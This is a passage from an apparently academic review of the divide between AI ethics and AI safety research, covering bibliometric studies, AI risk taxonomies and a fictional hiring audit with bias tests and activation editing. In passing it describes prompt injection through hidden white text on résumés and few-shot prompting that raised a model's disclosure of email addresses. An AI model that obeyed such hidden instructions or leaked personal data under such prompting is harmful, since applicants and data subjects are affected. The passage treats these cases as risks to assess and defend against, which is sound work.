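A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, did the scoring. It received each paper's title, abstract and full text, along with a description of each score. The scales have four points so that the model could not retreat to a middle value when it was unsure. To check its work, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. These were all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes, plus 100 random papers from the disengaged group. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

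$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of papers on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is not very high. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their scores when the reasons convinced them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62. These later values are a weaker check than they seem, because the human scores were no longer independent of the model's.

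The check also covers only 100 of the disengaged papers. Even if the model sorted all of these correctly, as many as 3% of the whole group, or about 100 papers, could still be misclassified. The three rarer modes contain only 163 papers combined, so an error of this size could substantially change the number of bridging papers, though it would hardly change the finding that most papers are disengaged.

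The definition of integration is a larger problem for anyone interested in algorithmic risk management. Under the model's instructions, a paper that combines a fairness metric with a robustness technique does not integrate the fields unless it also treats these as the concerns of each field and connects them. A paper on how to train a lending model that is both fair between groups and hard to attack would probably count as disengaged if it never discussed AI ethics or AI safety as fields, although a risk manager would find it more useful than most essays on how the two should cooperate.

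None of the 59 bridging papers addresses robustness to attackers, while about 20% of the disengaged papers do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the fields almost never integrate technical robustness research. People who write about both fields do seem to prefer questions of values and governance. But the scoring rules would exclude much of the technical work that combines robustness with fairness, so we can't conclude from this result that no such work exists.

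The choice of papers may also raise the share of disengagement. The safety collection includes work from a list of 35 laboratories and other sources, including Google Research and Meta. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list self-supervised learning, a general training technique, among the methods that appear only in the safety papers, which suggests that the collection contains some ordinary machine learning papers. We would not expect those papers to discuss AI ethics.

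AI ethics and AI safety research share many topics. Both study explanations, faulty benchmarks, changes in data after deployment, differential privacy, and ways to learn what people value. Ethics papers have also begun to cover jailbreaks. But the two fields often ask different questions about the same topic. For example, ethics researchers tend to ask whether a benchmark reveals unequal outcomes, while safety researchers ask whether it reveals poor performance or dangerous capabilities.

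Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge other limits. Their method finds patterns in topics but cannot fully capture an author's intentions or how deeply a paper engages with its subject. It covers only formal papers, so it may miss debates on social media and on forums such as LessWrong, where much discussion of AI safety happens. They also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer line of work that brings social science into safety research, because its meaning is still unclear. However, this work is one of the most likely places to find cooperation.

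### Gaps between the five research areas

Both studies compare ethics with safety, but neither measures the distances between individual research areas. Roytburg and Miller's keywords put data privacy and fairness under ethics, and robustness and most of interpretability under safety. A paper by a privacy specialist and a fairness specialist may therefore count as a collaboration within ethics, even though it joins two areas that a risk manager wants to connect. The gap between privacy and fairness research could be wider than the one between ethics and safety, and these figures would not show it.

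AI safety is not a single close community either, according to *What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post by social science PhD students. They mapped co-authorship in 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, hand-picked to represent what people in the field regard as its core. Over 95% of the 1,815 authors belonged to one connected network, but academics and company researchers formed distinct clusters. Under 10% of authors had more than one affiliation, yet they made up over 60% of those who scored highest for linking others. Most of them had moved between sectors in mid-career. The students compare the field to a "trading zone" in which universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge and money without merging.

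The work is provisional, and the students asked readers to help correct it. Commenters objected that 200 papers are too few and that the selection seemed to omit much of the research from fellowship programmes, whose mentors often come from universities. Still, the work suggests that researchers may be separated as much by who employs them as by what they study.

### Different standards of evidence

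There is much less evidence on what causes the separation. Researchers have documented that the fields differ in methods, backgrounds, institutions and funding, but they have not shown how much any of these differences contributes.

The most direct evidence of separation concerns methods. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about research with human participants, such as interviews, behavioural experiments and fieldwork. Most agreed that such research was valuable, but they disagreed about which methods produce valid evidence. Technical researchers tended to value it less than others did and collaborated less across disciplines.

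Different standards of evidence could keep researchers apart. For example, one researcher might interview 30 rejected loan applicants while another tests a lending model on 10,000 altered applications. The second may think 30 interviews prove very little, and the first may think the test measures nothing applicants care about. If they review each other's papers, both may recommend rejection.

The survey can't establish whether technical researchers collaborate less because they doubt other methods, or doubt other methods because they have rarely worked with people who use them. Bo and colleagues also divided people into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative researchers rather than into ethics and safety. An engineer who works on fairness and one who works on alignment could both be in the technical group, so the division may exist within each field as well as between them. Bo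 and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together, and people who avoid such events may hold stronger views.

Not all technical researchers are hostile, either. Many of those interviewed criticised the habit of reducing a complicated harm to one number. The obstacles respondents felt most were a lack of time, funding and access to participants. This suggests that some researchers avoid human studies for practical reasons, whatever they think of the method.

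Bo and colleagues use explainable AI as an example of what can go wrong when one kind of evidence dominates. Researchers built many tools on the assumption that people make better decisions when a system explains itself. Later experiments with people showed that explanations can make users rely on a system too much and decide worse, which technical tests of the explanations could not have revealed. Bo and colleagues also point to human–computer interaction, which began in engineering and made room for qualitative methods after deliberate advocacy, though researchers there still often sideline or misread such work.

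Roytburg and Miller suggest that two arguments keep the communities apart. One is the argument from distraction. In the other, which they call the scoping argument, engineers complain that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to implement in a model. People certainly make both arguments, but a co-authorship network contains no information about motives, so their role in the separation is conjecture. Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the fields overlap in topic. That overlap is weak evidence for their conclusion if, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found, researchers approach the same topics with different questions.

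### Disciplines and community culture

Researchers also arrive with different training. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) traces AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. It traces alignment to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory (the mathematics of steering machines) and to a newer community that wants to reduce existential risk. The paper argues that these groups talk past each other because they have different norms and have often had little contact. It also says that people in ethics believe developers can do something about social problems, while people in alignment doubt that developers can solve even the technical ones.

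These histories are well documented, but their effect today is less certain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open whether the tension comes from disagreement about values or from the disciplines each field inherited, and they suggest that anthropologists could investigate.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, *First Monday*, 2024) comes closest to such an investigation. It examines how people in AI safety form a community with shared values and methods through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imagined but typical career. A computer science student joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online forums about AI and the future of humanity, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted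 on the same forums. She could do all of this without meeting anyone from AI ethics.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the study as evidence that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and has close networks and its own jargon. It proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check and challenge their claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, avoiding academia's problems but perhaps losing some of its strengths.

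Ahmed and colleagues document how the AI safety community recruits and keeps its members. They do not study AI ethics in depth, so we can't tell from their work whether ethics researchers form an equally closed group. Many successful research communities also have their own jargon and advise their students on careers, so showing that these habits keep the fields apart would require comparing AI safety with a community that mixes more with other fields.

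Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that comparable research on AI ethics is scarce. One partial exception is *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a study of the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Of its 60 participants, 42 answered a question about their most important criticisms of the conference. Their worries concerned either the conference's role, including its relations with industry, government and traditional disciplines, or how its members treat each other and the culture that results. The ethics community evidently has its own tensions over disciplines and outsiders. But these are the views of a few dozen insiders about their own conference, and they don't measure its distance from AI safety.

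### Conferences, careers and funders

Roytburg and Miller argue that separate conferences, funding streams and university departments sustain the divide. Judging by their own data, specialised conferences seem to be only part of the explanation. Of the 6,442 papers, 1,349 come from the two ethics conferences and 112 from one on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The other 77% appeared at general conferences on machine learning or language processing, where researchers from both fields publish. A large conference may still send fairness papers and alignment papers to different reviewers and put them in different sessions. Roytburg and Miller note that even the conference on safe and ethical AI where they presented their paper tends to put the topics in different tracks.

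They also write that their data reveal a "high social and professional cost" of crossing the divide. The data contain nothing about jobs, promotions or rejected papers, so this too is conjecture. The researchers who do most to connect the fields are among the best connected in the network, which we would not expect if crossing usually ruined a career. Perhaps only well-established researchers can take the risk, while a doctoral student who needs publications in one field cannot. Testing this would require following early-career researchers over time. The nearest evidence comes from Bo and colleagues, whose respondents often reported tensions with mentors and institutions, though these concerned research with human participants rather than work across the two fields.

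Money has helped AI safety grow. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, made grants in 2022 that expanded the communities around effective altruism and longtermism, two movements whose ideas shaped AI safety. The fund closed within a year, when his company went bankrupt, but the community continued to do well. A funder mainly interested in catastrophic risk has little reason to pay for research on biased lending, so its grants may well strengthen AI safety without connecting it to fairness research.

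Much academic AI research also has ties to large technology companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) looked for any financial association between such companies and 267 computer science professors, including grants and past employment. It found one for 125 professors and none for 23, and could not determine the rest. The paper describes a clear conflict of interest and extends this concern to people who write about AI ethics. But if companies fund both fields, their money can explain the separation only if they reward different things in each.

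Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that funding, lobbying and geopolitical interests may be the main drivers of radical confrontation, but they did not study these factors. A better test would compare researchers who received grants for joint work with similar applicants who narrowly missed them, to see which group collaborated more across the fields after the grants ended.

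## Can one list of risks cover them all?

Fairness and alignment researchers could keep their separate conferences and methods and still use the same names for the same risks, but at the moment they often don't. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI risk repository* that "privacy" may refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. A shared risk taxonomy, an ordered list of kinds of risk with rules for sorting a given risk into it, could clear up some of this confusion. But Slattery and colleagues found 74 documents that classify AI risks, and these differ widely in what they cover. The researchers combined these classifications into the AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

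### How the MIT repository works

The team began in April 2024 with a search of academic databases. This search, citation searches and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 documents. Two reviewers used software that learns from their decisions and moves promising documents to the front of the queue, so they could stop before reading every title and abstract. This method can miss relevant documents. One of four papers the team already knew to be important was still several thousand places down the queue, and they found it only after changing the software's model. They attributed the problem to a bug. They kept 43 documents from this stage and later added 31 of the 122 that people suggested.

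The repository excludes documents about a single industry or a single kind of risk. A fairness researcher's detailed list of ways AI can treat people unfairly would therefore not qualify, while a general list with one line on bias could. As a result, the repository lacks some of the specialist knowledge that algorithmic risk management is supposed to pool.

Next, five people copied out each document's risk categories and subcategories in their original wording, which gave 1,725 entries. Slattery and colleagues call these "distinct risks", but a risk that ten documents mention can have ten entries, and a heading such as "privacy risks" counts separately from a subcategory about leaks. The total is therefore a better measure of how much people have written about AI risks than of how many different risks exist.

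François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, note that taxonomies often cover a risk's domain, its causes and its consequences. Slattery and colleagues found that causes and consequences would not fit into one scheme, so they made two. For each, they took a published taxonomy, tried to sort the entries into it, and revised it wherever entries didn't fit. The Causal Taxonomy has three questions:

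| Question | Answers, with share of entries |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk? | An AI system 42%, humans 38%, both or unclear 20% |
| Is it an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Yes 35%, no 35%, unclear 30% |
| When does it arise? | Before release 13%, after release 62%, both or unclear 25% |

The most common combination, at 18%, is a person who intentionally causes harm with a released system, as when a fraudster clones somebody's voice.

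Coders answered these questions by following each author's wording. "The model reproduces stereotypes" suggests that the AI is the cause, and "the developers chose unrepresentative data" suggests that people are, though both could describe the same lending model. Slattery and colleagues propose that regulators use training requirements for risks attributed to humans and technical standards for those attributed to AI. This seems risky because the attribution may depend on an author's phrasing.

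The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. It began as a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks, which had six areas, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious uses. Many entries about system safety, security attacks and competition between developers didn't fit, so the team added subdomains and a seventh domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The division between AI ethics and AI safety is therefore still visible, because much of AI safety has its own domain.

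### Where the research areas fall

| Research area | Closest subdomains | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | Discrimination and toxicity |
| Privacy | 2.1 Leaking or inferring sensitive information | Privacy and security |
| Robustness | 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks; 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Privacy and security; AI system safety |
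| Alignment | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | AI system safety |
| Interpretability | 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | AI system safety |

The other four domains are misinformation, malicious actors, human–computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. None clearly belongs to any of the five research areas. An organisation that joined all five would still need other experts to deal with job losses or data centres' energy use.

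Listing a lack of interpretability beside discrimination is odd, because opacity mostly hides harms that belong under other headings, and an assessor could count those harms twice. The examples in the supplement by Slattery and colleagues fit this pattern, and include users who can't find errors and auditors who can't check a system for bias.

Like opacity, "governance failure" and "competitive dynamics", which covers companies racing to release systems, are causes, harmful mostly because they lead to harms in other subdomains. Slattery and colleagues say in their summary that the Domain Taxonomy classifies risks by their effects, but elsewhere they say, more accurately, that it covers hazards as well as harms. Mixing causes and harms does little damage in a checklist, where a reminder to think about transparency is useful wherever it appears, but it becomes a problem when somebody tries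 to add up the entries.

### Three lists built for other purposes

AIR 2024 is a taxonomy of 314 kinds of risk that its developers drew from government regulations and company policies. Its benchmark, AIR-Bench 2024, contains prompts for each kind, so testers can check whether a language model refuses requests that a law or policy forbids. But the list would omit any risk that no government or company has written about, and a lender couldn't use the prompts to find out whether its scoring model rejects too many women.

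*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), which comes from a company that audits algorithms, objects that most taxonomies name risks without explaining how to test for them. It has 70 subcategories in ten categories and separates each risk from its mechanisms, the ways it can arise. It lists three mechanisms for leaks of personal data. In disclosure, someone enters the data into a conversation and the model later reveals it to another person. In memorisation, the model repeats data from its training. In cross-customer contamination, one customer's data reaches another.

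They illustrate disclosure with published test results for a 2023 version of GPT-4. The testers put email addresses into the model's input and measured how often it revealed them. It never did so when they simply asked, but the rate rose to 51% after they showed the model one example of a disclosure and to 84% after three. On Eticas's scale from 0 to 5, these rates have severities of 1, 4 and 5. The highest severity sets the grade:

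$$G = \max(1, 4, 5) = 5$$

This is an E, the worst grade. An average of the three rates, 45%, would hide how easily the model's protection fails under slight pressure. But a grade based on the maximum depends on how hard the auditor tries, because an extra test can make it worse but never better. A model with a C may be safer than one with an E, or its auditor may just have tried less hard.

The severity thresholds involve judgements too. Disclosure reaches severity 5 at a rate of 60%, but memorisation reaches it at 30%. Galdon Clavell and colleagues think memorisation is worse because the user doesn't know the data is exposed, whereas in disclosure the user entered it. They describe these thresholds as a first attempt and keep those for other risks private, so outsiders cannot check how Eticas would reach most of its grades.

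AIRO and VAIR are for organisations that want computers to read their risk records. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes AIRO as an ontology, a formal model of the kinds of thing in a subject and how they relate. AIRO represents what people use an AI system for and the risks of that use. VAIR supplies standard terms from the EU's AI Act and ISO standards to fill in the model. If all lenders recorded their scoring models this way, a regulator's software could search thousands of records for systems with a particular purpose and risk.

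Fixed, machine-readable names also prevent mix-ups between risks. In the published version of the MIT taxonomy, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons, and 4.3 is fraud. The page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* on the project's website reverses the two numbers, so a company that writes only "4.2" in its risk register could mean either.

Two lenders can share a format and still use the same term for different problems. AIRO and VAIR cover AI systems but leave out general-purpose models, the subject of much alignment research, because the AI Act has a different risk process for them.

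### One leak under two taxonomies

If a hospital's chatbot reveals a patient's diagnosis after an outsider types a crafted prompt, the incident fits two subdomains of the MIT taxonomy. The supplement by Slattery and colleagues mentions crafted prompts under privacy leaks, as a way to extract private information, and under security attacks, as a way to make a model produce unsafe outputs. Their coders had to choose the single most relevant subdomain. The causal labels are also uncertain, because the incident can be described as an intentional act by a human ("an attacker extracted a diagnosis") or an unintended one by an AI system ("the chatbot leaked a diagnosis").

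An auditor who used the Eticas taxonomy would probably file the incident under "sensitive-information leakage" and then ask how the diagnosis got into the chatbot's answer. If it came from the training data, the auditor would apply the stricter thresholds for memorisation. The crafted prompt would mainly show how hard someone had pushed the chatbot to disclose it.

| | MIT repository | Eticas taxonomy |
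|---|---|---|
| Kind of risk | Privacy leak or security attack | Sensitive-information leakage |
| Cause | Human or AI, intentional or not | Disclosure, memorisation or cross-customer contamination |
| Role of the crafted prompt | May decide the category | Affects how hard the test is |

Galdon Clavell and colleagues treat the category for leaked personal data in their Eticas taxonomy as an exact match for MIT's privacy subdomain. This could mislead anyone who combined records from both. Suppose two hospitals each have ten leaks. One uses the Eticas taxonomy and files all ten as leakage. The other uses MIT's and files four as privacy leaks and the six that involved attackers as security attacks. A regulator who relied on the match would conclude that the second hospital had less than half as many leaks. Coders could avoid this by giving an incident several labels, but then the labels would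 outnumber the incidents.

### How well do coders agree?

Nobody has properly tested how reliably people can apply the MIT taxonomy's categories. One person coded each entry and discussed it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked whether outsiders can use the categories reliably. In a trial, two reviewers agreed on whether to include 21 of 23 documents, but this did not test whether they would assign risks to the same categories.

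The closest evidence comes from Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They asked a language model, GPT-4o, to sort the risks in an earlier version of the repository, and it chose the same domain as the human coder 83% of the time. If all seven domains were equally common, we would expect about 14% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, would then be

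$$\kappa = \frac{0.83 - 0.14}{1 - 0.14} \approx 0.80$$

which is fairly high. The true value is probably a little lower, because chance agreement rises when some domains are more common than others.

This tested agreement on the seven broad domains, and the 24 subdomains are likely to be harder to agree on. The two possible labels for the hospital's leak both belong to "Privacy and security", so coders who chose different ones would have counted as agreeing. Some of the disagreements that Rao and colleagues found have no obvious right answer. For example, one entry concerned a perfect system that people use for something its creators never intended. GPT-4o put this under misuse, and the human coder put it under system safety.

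Rao and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify risks that developers had reported. Its labels matched human ones for 84% of a sample of 50. When the researchers later reviewed all the labels, they judged fewer than 1% to be wrong. People who see a label before making up their own minds will probably accept any reasonable one, so the review is good evidence that the labels are reasonable, but it doesn't show that two people working separately would choose the same ones.

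### What the lists leave out

The average document in the repository covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most complete covers 20. More than three quarters of the documents discuss system safety or socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only 7% discuss risks from several AI systems interacting, such as collusion, and 3% discuss AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems might have interests. A company that relied on one typical framework would therefore miss many kinds of risk.

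A risk may be rarely mentioned because it is new or because most authors think it unlikely, so these figures don't show which gaps matter. They also omit any risk that all 74 documents missed. We need sources other than expert lists to find such risks.

Developers are one such source. Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards, the documents that describe AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of these the developer had left the default template unchanged. Removing duplicates left 2,672 cards with distinct risk sections, about 0.6% of the total. Rao and colleagues extracted 2,863 risks from these cards and compared them with 967 risks from the repository and 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm that AI systems have caused.

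Developers mostly wrote about technical problems such as bias, safety failures and the limits of their models, and these accounted for over half of the recorded harms. Researchers paid more attention to governance, effects on society and the loss of human control over decisions, which accounted for under 15%. Both groups said relatively little about malicious use and misinformation, although these made up the largest share of incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that such harms are hard to foresee because they depend on how people behave.

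This is useful evidence that neither group should write the list alone, but weaker evidence that researchers worry about the wrong things, because the database relies on media reports. A faked video of a politician makes a better news story than a thousand wrongly rejected loan applicants who never learn why. The database also can't include catastrophes that haven't happened yet.

A list of risks can also be drawn from users' accounts. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues at Google examined 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to pick out 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI. They then used the model to build a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories from the posts, without starting from an existing one.

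They report that it covers the risks experts had already identified and adds more specific ones, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion, and employers adopting AI before it is ready. Whether the expert lists had missed these harms depends on how broadly we read their categories. Grief over a companion would fit MIT's subdomain on overreliance, which includes emotional dependence. But a company that saw only the word "overreliance" might not realise that it should plan carefully before shutting the product down. Any list can cover every risk if its categories are wide enough, but wider categories are less useful for deciding what to do.

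The study is better at finding kinds of harm than at counting them. Rowe and colleagues checked 50 posts that the language model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. They report that 70% of the accepted posts were genuine and that the model found 97% of the genuine ones in the sample. These figures imply that it had wrongly rejected only one post. But it rejected roughly nine times as many posts as it accepted. If it was wrong about one in 50 of those, it missed around 100,000 posts and found about 400,000:

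$$\text{share found} \approx \frac{400{,}000}{400{,}000 + 100{,}000} = 80\%$$

The 97% figure is probably too high, but one post is far too little evidence to settle it. Rowe and colleagues also warn that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Some posts express dread about what AI might do rather than describe something that happened.

### Why a list cannot rank risks

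A shared list is most useful at the risk identification stage. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when they review a design. This could help fairness specialists remember security attacks, or a security team remember unequal performance. It could also help an auditor see what a narrower framework omits. We don't yet know how large the benefit is. A simple test would be to give several teams the same system to assess, let half use the list, and compare the risks they find.

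The taxonomy names the risks in a risk register, but the assessor still has to estimate each risk's probability $p_i$ and severity $s_i$. Slattery and colleagues say the repository doesn't capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. Eticas's severity scores don't supply this missing information, at least in the published example, because they depend on how often a model fails a test. A chatbot with a hundred users could get the same score as one with a hundred million.

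The number of entries a risk has in a list doesn't show how serious it is. If an author divides discrimination into five subcategories and gives engineered pandemics one, discrimination gets five times as many entries, regardless of which would do more harm. Ranking risks by how often people mention them also gives different results depending on the source. Technical faults would rank near the top in model cards, governance would rank much higher in researchers' frameworks than in model cards, and malicious use and misinformation would come first in the incident database. All three rankings depend partly on what each group tends to notice and write down.

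Slattery and colleagues also say that organisations can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain. A company could do this by writing a paragraph on each of the 24 subdomains, without estimating how many people its system might harm.

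## What would each research area do inside a single risk process?

A checklist can remind an employer that its hiring software may discriminate, but somebody still has to find out whether it does, why, and what would stop it. Suppose a company has a language model score every job applicant's résumé, ranks the applicants by score, and interviews everyone above a fixed cut-off. This company and its figures are fictional, but the problem is real. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software to large employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

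### Planning and identifying the risks

At the planning stage, fairness specialists supply a measure and a limit. The company chooses the selection ratio as its measure and 0.80 as its warning level, following the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies published in 1978. Regulators generally treat a lower ratio as evidence that a hiring procedure puts a group at a disadvantage, but the rule is not a legal definition of discrimination.

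Alignment researchers would ask what the score is meant to predict. A model trained on recruiters' past decisions learns whom they liked, and those people may not have been the best at the job. Robustness specialists would list the conditions the system must handle, such as different job adverts and prompt wordings. Privacy specialists would ask whether the company needs to keep applicants' home addresses. Interpretability mainly affects the supplier contract at this point, because nobody can examine the model's internals later if the supplier refuses access.

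Each area then contributes hazards to the risk register. A fairness specialist might cite Amazon's abandoned résumé screener, which had learned from ten years of male-dominated hiring. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the screener marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Removing names would not be enough to prevent such bias. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a Google model guessed applicants' ethnicity from anonymised résumés. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 when the résumés contained clues about language and 0.11 when they did not. This is as much a privacy hazard as a fairness one, because the model inferred something the applicants had not disclosed.

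A security specialist would add to the register the risk that applicants hide instructions to the model in white text on a white page. Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so the personnel department could easily miss this risk if it wrote the register alone.

### Analysing the risks

The company tests the model on 1,000 past applicants from each of two groups. It selects 300 from group $b$ and 210 from group $a$:

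$$\text{selection ratio} = \frac{210/1000}{300/1000} = 0.70$$

This is below 0.80. With only 20 applicants in each group, six interviews against four would give an even lower ratio, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 90 people in samples this large. The ratio also depends on which outcome the company compares. If it compared rejection rates, 70% and 79%, the ratio would be 0.89 and the same gap would look much smaller.

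The 0.70 doesn't show whether the model treats equally qualified people differently. To find out, testers can use pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. Gao and colleagues gave 14 language models 24,024 such pairs each, with names typical of Black and white Americans. Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer cancel out. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, so the gap was

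$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

The 13 newer models showed either no significant gap or one that favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, though they tested only one older model. The company therefore can't assume which group a model will favour, and it should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

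Suppose the company puts names typical of group $b$ on group $a$'s 1,000 résumés, and the number of interviews rises from 210 to 246. The names then explain 36 of the 90 missing interviews. The other 54 may come from real differences in experience or from other clues to group membership, such as the applicant's college. *PopResume* (2026) points out that changing a demographic detail by hand breaks its natural connection with the rest of the résumé, so this kind of test cannot separate the ways group membership affects the score.

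Robustness specialists next check whether the ratio holds when the prompt changes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that it may not. They gave models 111 real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to signal race and sex, and included instructions not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, interview rates in four open models differed by race by less than about two percentage points. When they added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

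Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same setting. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, then returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks used an older Claude model for this last test because the newer one rejected nearly everybody. An employer that tested one prompt and used another could therefore badly misjudge its own system.

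The fictional company's full results might look like this:

| Test | Invented result | What the company does next |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 30% and 21%, a ratio of 0.70 | Looks for the cause |
| Swapped names | 21% rises to 24.6% | Looks for other clues to group membership |
| 20 versions of the prompt | Ratios from 0.61 to 0.78 | Judges the system, and any fix, by the lowest ratio |
| Neutralising the model's internal signal for group membership | 21% rises to 25.2%; group $b$ stays at 30% | Considers the edit as a safeguard |
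| Attempts to extract phone numbers | 6 of 500 people in the training data, 0 of 500 others | Retrains without contact details |
| Résumés padded with words from the advert | Padded version scores higher in 70% of pairs | Checks whether the score predicts good work |

The privacy test needs a comparison group of people who were not in the training data. If testers could obtain as many phone numbers for this group as for people who were in the data, the model would probably be guessing from area codes rather than repeating what it had memorised. The padding test, which belongs to alignment, could change the whole project, because if the model gives higher scores for copied keywords, a selection ratio of 1 would only mean that it picks the wrong people from both groups at the same rate.

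### Deciding what to do

At the evaluation stage, the company compares the lowest ratio, 0.61, with its limit of 0.80 and rejects the system as it stands. The company also needs an estimate of harm, which the ratio does not provide. If 5,000 people from group $a$ apply each year, names alone will keep about 180 of them from getting an interview.

The quickest remedy would be to add points to group $a$'s scores until the rates match. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, an article on the OECD's AI website, warns that US law forbids changing scores based on protected characteristics. It adds that an audit of outcomes alone, such as the one New York City requires for automated hiring tools, would not detect the adjustment. An auditor therefore also has to find out how the company achieved its figures.

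The company could instead edit the model's internals. Suppose this raises the ratio to 0.84 with the usual prompt but only to 0.79 with the least favourable one. The model would still miss the limit, so the company would have to restrict which prompts recruiters can use, find another safeguard, or abandon the system. After any change to the model, the company should repeat the privacy and alignment tests, because the old results came from a different version.

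The company found the gap, its dependence on the prompt and the effect of names without looking inside the model. Interpretability provided a possible remedy and some evidence about the cause. Experiments on hiring and on hidden objectives test how useful interpretability is for both fairness and alignment.

### Can researchers remove hiring bias from inside a model?

A language model represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about people from two groups, such as men and women, and used the difference between the averages, with some rescaling, as the direction that represents the trait. They then edited the activations while the model was running. If $v$ is an activation, $u$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $m$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it, the edit is

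$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - m)\,u$$

For example, if men average 2 along this direction and women average 6, every applicant gets a value of 4. The rest of the activation stays the same.

The edit reduced the gaps in the four open models to less than 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. In settings where they had shown no bias before the edit, the overall share of applicants they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

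The result is more convincing because Karvonen and Marks found the directions in short, artificial scenarios and then applied them to real résumés, so they did not simply fit the edit to the test. The edit also worked when the résumés contained no names but mentioned a historically Black college or a mostly white one of similar standing. An employer that only removed names would have left this clue in.

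Editing requires access to a model's internals, so a company that rents a commercial model through the internet usually can't do it. The experiment left out detailed job descriptions, covered only Black and white candidates and two sexes, and did not test a real hiring process. It measured whether the model treats matched résumés alike, so it does not show that the edit would close a gap caused by differences in experience or education.

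In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) extended this work to smaller models. They found a direction for expertise by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with ones such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Pushing a model's activations along that direction changed its hiring decisions. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, normally recommended hiring 49.6% of candidates. This rose to 74.6% when the researchers pushed towards expertise and fell to 24.8% when they pushed away.

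The models' internal expertise scores also varied with candidates' race and sex, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour can miss hidden bias. This is possible, and it would fit with Karvonen and Marks's finding that adding company details to a prompt can reveal a gap that a simpler prompt did not. But pushing the score strongly can change decisions even if the small difference due to a candidate's name never does. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the score may not measure what that model bases its decisions on. The finding is a good reason for an employer to test more prompts, but it is not yet evidence that any applicant lost an interview.

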